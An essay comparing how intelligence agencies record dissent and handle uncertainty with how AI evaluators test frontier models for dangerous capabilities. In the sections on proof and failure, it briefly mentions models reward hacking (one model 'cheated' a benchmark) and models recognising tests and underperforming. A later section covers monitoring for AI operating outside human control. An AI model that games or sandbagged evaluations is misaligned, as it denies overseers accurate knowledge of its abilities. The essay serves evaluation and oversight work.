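For decades, an agency that rejected part of a National Intelligence Estimate could "take a footnote", which put its name and objection at the bottom of the page. The agencies later moved dissents into the main text, next to the judgements they dispute. A recorded dissent here means a disagreement printed with the majority's judgement, along with its author and reasons. Readers can ask the dissenting agency what it knows, and reviewers can check years later who was right. The State Department's intelligence bureau got credit for doubting the Iraq estimate because it had recorded its doubts before the war.

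However, only agencies have the right to dissent in an estimate. A CIA analyst who disagrees with the CIA cannot add a footnote, and must persuade a superior or hope that another agency shares the same doubts. A lone evaluator at an AI company is in much the same position, so copying the agencies' rule would not help unless it also covered individuals.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq. The act required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for "alternative analysis", or red-team analysis, in which people challenge the information and conclusions in intelligence reports. The director also had to appoint someone who takes no part in writing the reports to review finished ones and check, among other things, whether the writers expressed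 their uncertainty properly. But the act requires alternative analysis only "as appropriate", so officials can decide that a given report does not need it.

A directive that followed from the act requires the agencies to carry out regular competitive analysis, in which one group tests another's conclusions (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). In 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq failure went further and asked for groups "licensed to be troublesome", but it warned against groups that always take the harder line, as Team B did in 1976.

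### Likelihood and confidence

The most detailed rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts are supposed to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators, signs that would make an alternative more or less likely if detected. When two agencies' judgments differ significantly, analysts should tell their readers.

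Analysts must also choose their words for likelihood from one of two fixed sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

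Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 30% and the others put it at 3%. On this scale the first would write "unlikely" and the others "almost no chance", so a reader could see that they disagreed. But evaluators who put the chance at 21% and 44% would both write "unlikely", although one thinks the capability twice as probable. The scale also has no term for anything below 1%, and a 0.7% chance can matter if the harm is great enough. Printing the number beside the word would solve both problems.

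Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good a basis the analyst has for a judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give even odds on a coup in a closed country, but with low confidence, because one good source could change the estimate completely. Senior officials complained that they could not tell likelihood and confidence apart, and since 2015 analysts have had to put them in separate sentences.

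This did not end the confusion. Researchers at the agencies' own National Intelligence University reviewed the practice up to April 2019 and found that agencies used different criteria for confidence, and that most papers seemed to default to "moderate". They also pointed out that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. For example, it makes no sense to say with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow. The researchers listed four options for the agencies, including replacing confidence levels altogether.

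The agencies had tried numbers much earlier. Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do. In a 1976 pilot, DIA analysts used percentages for the chance that a judgement was right and letters for their confidence in the sources. The agency soon dropped the pilot, according to NIU's researchers, although some later papers still gave numerical odds.

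### Where COVID-19 came from

The agencies used these rules in public when they assessed how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In August 2021, ODNI published a summary of their views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates estimates, judged with low confidence that the first person infected had most likely caught the virus from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that the first infection had most likely come from an incident connected with a laboratory. Analysts at three more agencies could not settle on either explanation.

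The summary did not name the agencies, but some of the names came out later. In February 2023 the director of the FBI confirmed that his agency favoured the laboratory explanation with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy, which had been undecided, had by then come to the same conclusion with low confidence. An ODNI report that June named both agencies, noted that their reasons differed, and listed the CIA as undecided. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it now thought a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, though it still considered both explanations plausible.

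A vote in 2021 would have shown readers that most agencies with an opinion favoured a natural origin, but not that the only dissenter was the most confident or that three agencies had no view. When the CIA changed its mind, readers could see that it had moved from undecided to weakly favouring a laboratory leak, a much smaller change than a headline might suggest.

The 2021 summary also described evidence that could settle the question, such as a route traced from an animal to the first patient, or proof that a laboratory in Wuhan had been handling the virus or a close relative before the outbreak. Neither had become public when the CIA changed its view, and the agency announced no decisive new evidence. It published the judgement two days after the Senate confirmed John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, as its director. Officials said the review had begun under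 the previous administration.

Most of the reasoning is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FBI was more confident because it had better evidence or because it applied a different standard. No one can judge which agencies were right while the origin is unknown. The episode shows that agencies can report a disagreement for years without forcing a consensus, but not that doing so made any of them more accurate.

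### Making dissent an office's job

Agencies can record dissent only if someone disagrees, and in October 1973 hardly any US analysts were predicting war in the Middle East. On 6 October, the day the war began, a daily intelligence bulletin reported that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. Three weeks later William Colby, the new director of the CIA, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work.

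Colby's staff soon tried devil's advocates, using one at a meeting of China analysts and another on a 1974 paper about Soviet détente policy. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, a senior official on the staff, suggested printing an advocate's objections in an annex and clearly labelling them as artificial.

The staff then spent most of a year studying whether to make the arrangement permanent. They relied mainly on interviews with current and former managers and with the officers responsible for estimates, whose papers an advocate would attack. Most of the people interviewed opposed the idea. Some said that an advocate would drift towards extreme positions because everyone would know the advocate was playing a role. Others pointed to short deadlines. One officer asked what readers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody could show to be correct, and whether the agencies should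 "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it".

Richard Shryock, who led the unit that ran the study, had a good answer to that question. He thought a challenger should mainly help analysts notice what they had overlooked, rather than give readers another opinion, and would therefore need a fresh perspective more than expert knowledge. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of estimates, remained unconvinced. He accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but warned that it would be rash to assume they always are. But a challenger can argue against the majority without assuming that it is always wrong.

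In February 1975 Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham on Colby's staff, proposed a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if they were wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal, so the plan appears to have failed before anyone measured whether devil's advocates improved estimates. According to the study, managers had been most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. A 1977 review of estimates described one use of an advocate as "very useful", but a single case is little evidence of whether the method works.

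Israel went further after the same war and set up a review department in its military intelligence directorate to challenge the analysts' conclusions, with the right to take its objections to senior officials. Israelis often call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to Israeli press reports, the department's head warned several times in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, but the official assessment did not change.

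If those reports are right, the department did its job, but the people it was meant to influence did not respond. A permanent critic, like any appointed advocate, is easy to discount. But the department's overall usefulness cannot be judged from one failure without also counting its other challenges, including any that led analysts to correct a mistake before it mattered.

The CIA chose a looser arrangement. Two days after the 11 September attacks, its director, George Tenet, ordered a "Red Cell" to be created to write papers that would provoke thought without claiming to be authoritative. In March 2003, for example, the group considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile. Its members could raise unlikely possibilities without first getting every agency to agree, which should help when analysts have failed to imagine something. However, such papers are hard to score because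 they do not claim to be right.

### How to compare explanations in a matrix

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), analysts score each item of evidence against several hypotheses and favour the one with the least evidence against it. The method does not depend on anyone disagreeing. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to stop analysts from picking the first plausible explanation and then looking for support.

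Suppose a model has failed all ten tasks in a hacking test. The team first lists possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, the elicitation was weak, or the test was faulty. It then lists the evidence and takes each item in turn, checking whether it fits each explanation.

| Evidence | Model lacks the ability | Elicitation was weak | Test was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model failed all ten tasks | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
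| An older, weaker model also failed them all | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A human expert solved all ten in the same set-up | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The model found the flaw in seven tasks, then got lost when its tool cut off long outputs | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against the explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The older model's failure does not help the team choose among the three explanations, because they would expect it under each one. Say the team starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and thinks this result had a 90% chance of occurring under each explanation. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 45%, 27% and 18%. These add up to 90%, and dividing each by 90% gives 50%, 30% and 20% again. Adding twenty more items of this kind would make the report longer without helping an evaluator understand why the model failed.

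The last two items do distinguish between the explanations. The expert's success counts against a faulty test, and the model's partial progress counts against a lack of ability, so weak elicitation is the leading explanation. The team next checks how much this depends on any one item. If the expert turns out to have used a different version of the test, the evidence against a faulty test disappears, and that explanation ties with weak elicitation. The team then reports all three explanations and says what would change its mind. The obvious next step here is to repair the tool and rerun the test.

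The labels can mislead, though, because a result counts as "consistent" with an explanation whether that explanation made it certain or merely possible. Suppose the model was sure to fail all ten tasks if it lacked the ability or the test was faulty, but had only a 40% chance of failing them all if the elicitation was weak. The first row would still read "consistent" three times, but by Bayes' rule the result would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 61% and lower the probability of weak elicitation from 30% to 15%. Setting that row aside would therefore discard useful evidence.

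The totals also depend on how the team divides up the evidence. If someone lists the expert's ten successes separately, the faulty-test explanation has ten items against it instead of one. More than one explanation may also be true. A team that finds a broken tool has a good reason to repeat the test, but the model may fail again because it also lacks the ability.

### What the tests of ACH found

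In a 2016 review for the research organisation RAND, Artner and colleagues found that the agencies had promoted analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and similar techniques for years but had done little to test them. The few earlier experiments had given mixed results. In a study published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College, structured hypothesis testing greatly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and made little difference in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people who had never worked in intelligence.

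Later experiments were no more encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with a known probabilistic answer, either with or without ACH. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and there were signs that it might make judgements less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) tested the version taught to British intelligence staff and found that it did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on the order in which it arrives.

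Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with untrained colleagues from the same group. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained ones gave slightly more accurate probabilities. A statistical correction worked much better than ACH. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. A team could use that average as its best estimate and also print the individual figures, so that readers could still see any dissent.

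Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) explained why such techniques might do harm. A method designed to reduce overconfidence can make analysts underconfident, and the agencies had no measure to detect this. Breaking a problem into many small judgements can also add random error, because analysts may be inconsistent each time they fill in a cell of a matrix. Two evaluators might agree about everything that happened in a test and still fill in several cells differently.

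Defenders of structured techniques reply that these methods target known weaknesses in human thinking. They also point out that analysts are meant to use the techniques in groups, whereas the Mitre experiment tested people working alone. This is a better argument than their claim that agencies would hardly have spent so much on the techniques if analysts found them useless, since organisations do keep up popular training that does not work. Defenders also value a matrix because it lets colleagues see how someone reached a conclusion. This could help a dissenter even if it does not improve accuracy, because two people who disagree about why a model failed can find the row they disagree on and look for a test that would settle it.

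Artner and colleagues also examined 63 finished intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. None identifiably used ACH, though analysts may have used it without mentioning it. Papers that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes. However, the reviewers judged quality themselves and did not check whether predictions came true. More careful analysts may also have been more likely to use the techniques.

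### Wording that nobody can mark wrong

Dissent can also disappear as agencies negotiate the wording of an estimate. If the majority's judgement is vague enough to cover the minority's view, the minority has nothing to dissent from. In June 1973 Kissinger asked Colby to avoid "consensus language" and have analysts set out the alternatives.

Vague wording also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Riehle describes a 1951 review by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee of 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". They admitted that the committee had sometimes written "somewhat equivocally" and left itself plenty of room for error. The committee had also failed to predict the Berlin blockade or the invasion of South Korea, and a tally of written judgements does not include events that nobody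 wrote about.

More recent reviewers have had the same trouble. When Mandel and Barnes examined forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit, only 80% were clear enough to score, although the unit did very well on those. A 2016 evaluation of US naval intelligence papers classed 45% of judgements as unclear. When a judgement is unclear, a dissenter who turns out to be right may get no credit, because the majority can say its wording allowed for both outcomes.

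The agencies check their papers regularly, but mostly for compliance with Directive 203. Each year, ODNI's evaluators score a random sample of papers from 0 to 3 on each standard except accuracy, which they normally leave out because it is hard to establish. A paper can therefore score well for including an alternative that its writers never took seriously. Riehle cites critics who worry about this kind of box-ticking.

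Even a well-drafted, accurate estimate may not lead anyone to act. In October 1990 a US estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up and that violence would follow, but it had little influence on policy. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and some who considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia did not want to accept the conclusion.

Summaries can also obscure a dissent, as the public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate did by leaving out the dissenters' names. Directive 203 requires a clear main message at the start, which could have a similar effect if writers took it to mean leaving out the disagreement. A short line naming the dissenter and giving their probability would fit into most summaries.

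### Pressure from above

From 2014, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had to report on how Iraqi forces were doing against the Islamic State. The command was training and advising those forces, so its analysts were in effect judging their own commanders' work. In May 2015 one analyst formally complained that senior intelligence officers were imposing a "false narrative" of Iraqi success, and a second made similar accusations. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) put the number of analysts who formally complained at two, not the 50 reported in the press, and noted that other witnesses supported some of the two analysts' claims.

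A House Joint Task Force (2016) largely sided with the analysts. It found that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than its senior analysts' views, and usually more optimistic than events justified. In a survey, 40% of analysts said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. The task force also found that leaders repeatedly used unpublished reports from coalition forces to change the analysis, apparently only to make it more optimistic. But its evidence was limited. It interviewed five of the command's analysts and spoke to the first complainant by phone, but four other analysts declined interviews and the Defense Department withheld some material the task force requested.

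*Report of Investigation on Allegations Related to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (Fine, 2017), testimony to Congress by the acting inspector general, describes an investigation in which staff interviewed 120 witnesses and collected more than 17 million files. They found no proof that leaders had falsified intelligence or had distorted it systematically or intentionally. They also compared the first and final versions of 140 randomly chosen reports. Edits did not significantly favour either side over the whole period, but between October 2014 and January 2015, more edits made the Islamic State look weaker than made it look stronger.

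Almost half of the analysts who gave investigators an opinion still believed the intelligence was being skewed, for example by requiring stronger proof for bad news than for good news. Fine called this belief a serious problem in itself and blamed it partly on leaders who changed procedures without explaining why. In one case, several analysts wanted to raise the warning level for Iraq in May 2014, but their leaders waited until after Mosul fell in June. The inspector general judged that the leaders had acted reasonably and in good faith, though the delay made analysts trust them less. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017) quotes senior House members who called the perception of distortion "understandable and widespread".

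Both investigations could be right, because reports can become too optimistic without anyone meaning to mislead. An editor might receive ten reports of good news and ten of bad news, each with a 50% chance of being confirmed by a second source before the deadline. If the editor requires confirmation only for bad news, the summary will contain ten good reports and about five bad ones. Every sentence in it could be true, and the editor could sincerely believe the requirement was rigorous. The inspector general did not establish that Central Command's leaders worked this way. Any evaluation team could copy the investigators' method and count how many edits make a model look safer and how many make it look more dangerous.

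Directive 203 was in force throughout. Fine thought better use of its rule on alternatives could have reduced the conflict, and recommended that the command's leaders require analysis of alternatives. The task force was troubled that neither the command nor ODNI had taken visible steps to improve matters after receiving the survey results in December 2015. Congress now requires a yearly survey of analysts about objectivity, which helps only if someone acts on the results.

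In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The previous month, the council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. President Trump had claimed that the government was directing them when he invoked an eighteenth-century law to deport alleged gang members. The *New York Times* reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for changes to the assessment so that opponents could not use it against Gabbard or the president.

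Gabbard's office, however, said that she had dismissed the two officials because they had politicised intelligence, and that she was trying to end such abuses. The public record does not prove either side's account of her motives. But the officials lost their posts soon after their council contradicted the president, and that timing alone could make other analysts more cautious.

The rules ensured that readers of the council's assessment would see a dissent from FBI analysts, who agreed with most of the assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel to the United States. The rules could not protect the people responsible for the majority view.

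## How does testing an AI model differ from estimating a foreign capability?

Intelligence agencies record dissent partly because they may not learn for years who was right. AI evaluators can usually access the model they disagree about, and can often test it again the same day. But they tend to have less time than analysts do, and many work for the company that wants to release the model. The table compares the two jobs on the points that most affect a minority view.

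| | Testing an AI model | Estimating a foreign capability | Effect on a minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators can run, copy and alter the model | Analysts work from photographs, intercepts and reports | A dissenting evaluator can often ask for an experiment |
| Proof | One genuine success shows that an ability exists, but failures show only that those attempts failed | A clear photograph can prove that a weapon exists, but the other side may hide it | An ability is easier to prove than to rule out |
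| Independence | The team works for one company | Several agencies have their own chiefs | No second agency can take up the evaluator's case |
| Tempo | New models arrive every few weeks | Agencies may revise a judgement over years | There is little time to test, but another chance comes soon |
| Feedback | Many forecasts resolve within months | Some questions stay open for decades | Colleagues can check a dissenter's record |

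### Access

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, so evaluators can copy it, run hundreds of attempts side by side, and change one tool at a time to see its effect. John McCone could press for spy flights over Cuba in 1962 because he ran the CIA, but an evaluator with a similar hunch may need only a few days and some computing power to test it. Colleagues therefore need a better reason to refuse the test than officials do when deciding whether to risk a plane.

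Evaluators can also check how well their search works by running it on a model they know has the ability. British intelligence couldn't check its methods this way, because it had no country similar to Germany that it knew was building an atomic bomb.

A model's ability depends partly on the tools around it, so it can grow after testing ends even if nobody changes the model. OpenAI says it watches for better ways to elicit a model's abilities and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Outside testers may also have only brief access. METR had a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

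### Proof

If a model breaks into a hardened test network once, without help and without having seen the answer, it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have brought it out. This is why OpenAI's framework treats a one-time result as a lower bound.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes performance, which evaluators can observe, from capability, which they have to infer. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read, but that wouldn't show that dogs have no intelligence. Even if the test works well for people, it doesn't work on dogs. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they give an AI model a test designed for humans.

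A model's success can also mislead. Models sometimes find a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026 METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Even a genuine success proves only that the model can do that particular task. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's software tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, and very few punish mistakes as real work does.

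A dissenter who has seen one clean success should therefore claim that the model has the ability the task required. The claim that a criminal could use that ability against a real company needs separate evidence.

### How a capable model can fail

Weak elicitation is a common cause of false failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR's staff try to avoid this. Before the main test, they run a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), and fix anything that makes the model fail for irrelevant reasons.

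How hard evaluators should try depends on who will have the model. If a company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), OpenAI's framework calls for training the model further as part of the test, since an attacker could do the same. A failure without that training would be poor evidence about what an attacker could achieve.

A model may also run out of time or computing power. METR limits how long each attempt can last and how much text the model can process, then checks whether a limit was too low. The number of attempts also matters. METR makes six attempts at each task. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, all six would fail 74% of the time, but an attacker who could try 100 times would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Six attempts may be enough to estimate average success across many tasks, but a team that wants to rule out a dangerous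 ability should consider how many attempts an attacker would get.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should take about a day, but the software breaks or the tasks need repair, and staff often have to restart. Mistakes can also occur in the analysis after the runs finish. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its published measurements.

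Finally, a model may recognise a test and perform worse than it could. OpenAI's framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. A model might also adapt to an evaluator's precautions, which broken software doesn't do, so this is where the evaluator's work is most like that of an analyst facing deliberate deception.

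A dissenter who thinks a failure was false should name the suspected cause, because different causes need different remedies. More attempts won't repair a broken task, and a better scaffold won't help if the time limit is too short. If the dissenter suspects all these causes and can't rank them, colleagues may reasonably ask for a quick check of each before agreeing to anything larger.

### Independence

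The State Department's intelligence bureau, which doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, answered to the Secretary of State and could dissent under its own name. In AI testing, the evaluator, their manager and the people who set the release date all work for the same company. Under OpenAI's framework, the company also decides whether a release needs deeper testing by outsiders and, if so, arranges it "when available and feasible".

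Analysts who work under different chiefs may still not reach independent judgements. Most US agencies made the same mistake about Iraq, and the analysts at Central Command were reporting on a campaign run by their own commanders.

An AI company has no second agency to disagree with it. External review, in which an outside organisation assesses a developer's risk judgement after seeing non-public evidence, can partly fill that gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes one such review. METR spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up.

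METR could publish that disagreement because its staff don't work for Anthropic. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But Anthropic had invited METR in and could remove non-public information from the published review, whereas the State Department's bureau didn't need the CIA's invitation to dissent.

### Tempo

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model. Between 4 February and 8 May 2026, it added results for six models to its public list, but it still had none for three other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already cited frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. A minority warning often concerns something the automated tests leave out, so a dissenter may need extra time to investigate it, for example four days when the release is three days away.

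Even summaries of the evidence go out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, needed an update that same year. They cited a study of software and research tasks. In January, the best AI systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. By August, they succeeded as often on tasks that take a person over two hours. METR, which makes such measurements, calls this task length a model's time horizon.

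By contrast, US agencies were still revising their judgements on the origin of COVID-19 more than three years after publishing a summary of them. Events can also overtake an intelligence estimate quickly. A spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba 25 days after the 1962 estimate.

Because new models are released often, a dissenter soon gets another chance to make their case. If a team shelves a hypothesis until a more capable model appears, it may have to reopen it within weeks. But the same release will also reopen every other hypothesis shelved on that condition. A team with forty such hypotheses would need to rank them or choose narrower conditions, such as a new model completing a step that the previous one failed.

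### Feedback

An evaluator can find out fairly soon whether a forecast about AI was right, so a team can score its forecasts. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a dissenter gives each of 20 suspected abilities a 30% chance of being real, while colleagues give each 3%. If four turn out to be real, the totals are:

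Dissenter: 4 × 0.49 + 16 × 0.09 = 3.40

Colleagues: 4 × 0.9409 + 16 × 0.0009 ≈ 3.78

The dissenter did better than the colleagues, even though 16 of the 20 suspicions were wrong. If three had been real instead of four, the colleagues would have done better. Without a written record, the colleagues would probably remember the 16 false alarms in the first case, and the dissenter would remember the three successes in the second.

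A claim is harder to score when it concerns one particular model. If an evaluator thinks in March that the current model can build a certain exploit, and a newer model builds it in June, that doesn't prove the evaluator was right about the March model. Someone has to retest the older model with better tools. A company can do this if it has kept the model, but its staff may have little reason to once the newer one is out.

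Forecasters have often expected AI to pass tests later than it did, as they did with the mathematics olympiad and the virology troubleshooting test.

People who follow AI more closely have made similar mistakes. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, a researcher who later joined METR made forecasts for the year. Within weeks, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

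Another forecast was about the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors models by reading that reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median prediction that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way.

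Expectations of AI progress have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

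Test scores may also exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared projections from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI handled much shorter tasks in real research than projected. METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

This record gives a team some reason to raise its estimate that the next model will pass a given test, but much less reason to raise its estimate that a model that passes could cause the harm the test stands in for. A dissenter who cites past underestimates should say which of these claims they are arguing for.

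### When the tests run out

Evaluators lose much of their advantage over analysts when a test becomes saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to separate safe from dangerous levels of ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't, to place the model between them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its recently expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

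Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

The reason lies in how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in a simple form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

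Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 55-hour horizon would complete 98%. That is a difference of about four tasks in 100, so four broken tasks could hide it. The gap is wider on 16-hour tasks, at 50% against 77%. But with only five such tasks, the weaker model would complete 2.5 on average and the stronger one 3.9, so one or two lucky results could reverse their order.

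Evaluators cannot safely fill the gap by extending the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's old tasks were no longer good enough for precise comparisons, but METR thought they could still reveal a model far stronger than those publicly known at the time.

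In November 2026 METR published new measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that measurement remains difficult in the title of the work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

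Open-ended tasks let evaluators measure stronger models, but people often have to mark the results. Two experts may also disagree about whether an evaluation design is useful, and rerunning the model won't settle that. When people do the marking, teams should keep each marker's score and reasons as well as the average.

METR's review of Anthropic shows that testing an AI model can closely resemble intelligence work. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's best estimate for October was a speed-up of about two, right at the threshold, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

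The reviewers had to combine internal test scores, training data and interviews, much as an analyst combines reports from different sources. They gave little weight to informal staff polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times during the review, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgement, much as the public must trust agencies that keep their sources secret.

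### Bringing intelligence methods into AI monitoring

Some researchers want to apply intelligence methods directly to AI. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about using open-source intelligence, which relies on publicly available information, to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The paper argues that developers concentrate on laboratory tests and give too little attention to what happens once a system is in use.

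Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 kinds of trace and give priority to three. Monitors could collect transcripts that users have posted, look for unexpected connections between an AI system and outside servers, and check a system's explanations to its operators against its actions. They propose that an international body, independent of AI developers, do this monitoring.

Such a body could give a dissenting evaluator evidence that the employer does not control. For example, if a team has concluded that a model can't carry out a long attack alone, a public transcript of the model completing most of one would be a good condition for reopening that conclusion. But an ability that nobody has used won't appear in any transcript, so a lack of suspicious transcripts would be only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

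Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most useful records belong to companies, and a model running on someone's own computer leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find. There has also been no confirmed case on which to try the proposed methods.

### Which intelligence lessons transfer

The most useful habit to copy is deciding in advance what evidence would change the team's mind. Analysts who name a warning sign have to wait for it to appear, but evaluators can often test for it the same week. So an evaluation team has less excuse than the CIA's analysts had in 1973 for letting the first sign pass and waiting for another.

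Keeping likelihood separate from confidence also applies to AI testing, and it matters more as tests saturate. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies roughly an even chance that the company had reached its threshold, but its basis was weak. A leader would need to hear both the likelihood and how weak its basis was.

Long negotiations over wording are a poor example for evaluators to follow. Intelligence agencies negotiate because several chiefs have to approve one text and can seldom settle the question by experiment. If two evaluators have a week and disagree about whether a model failed because of its tools, they should spend most of that week fixing the tools and retesting the model.

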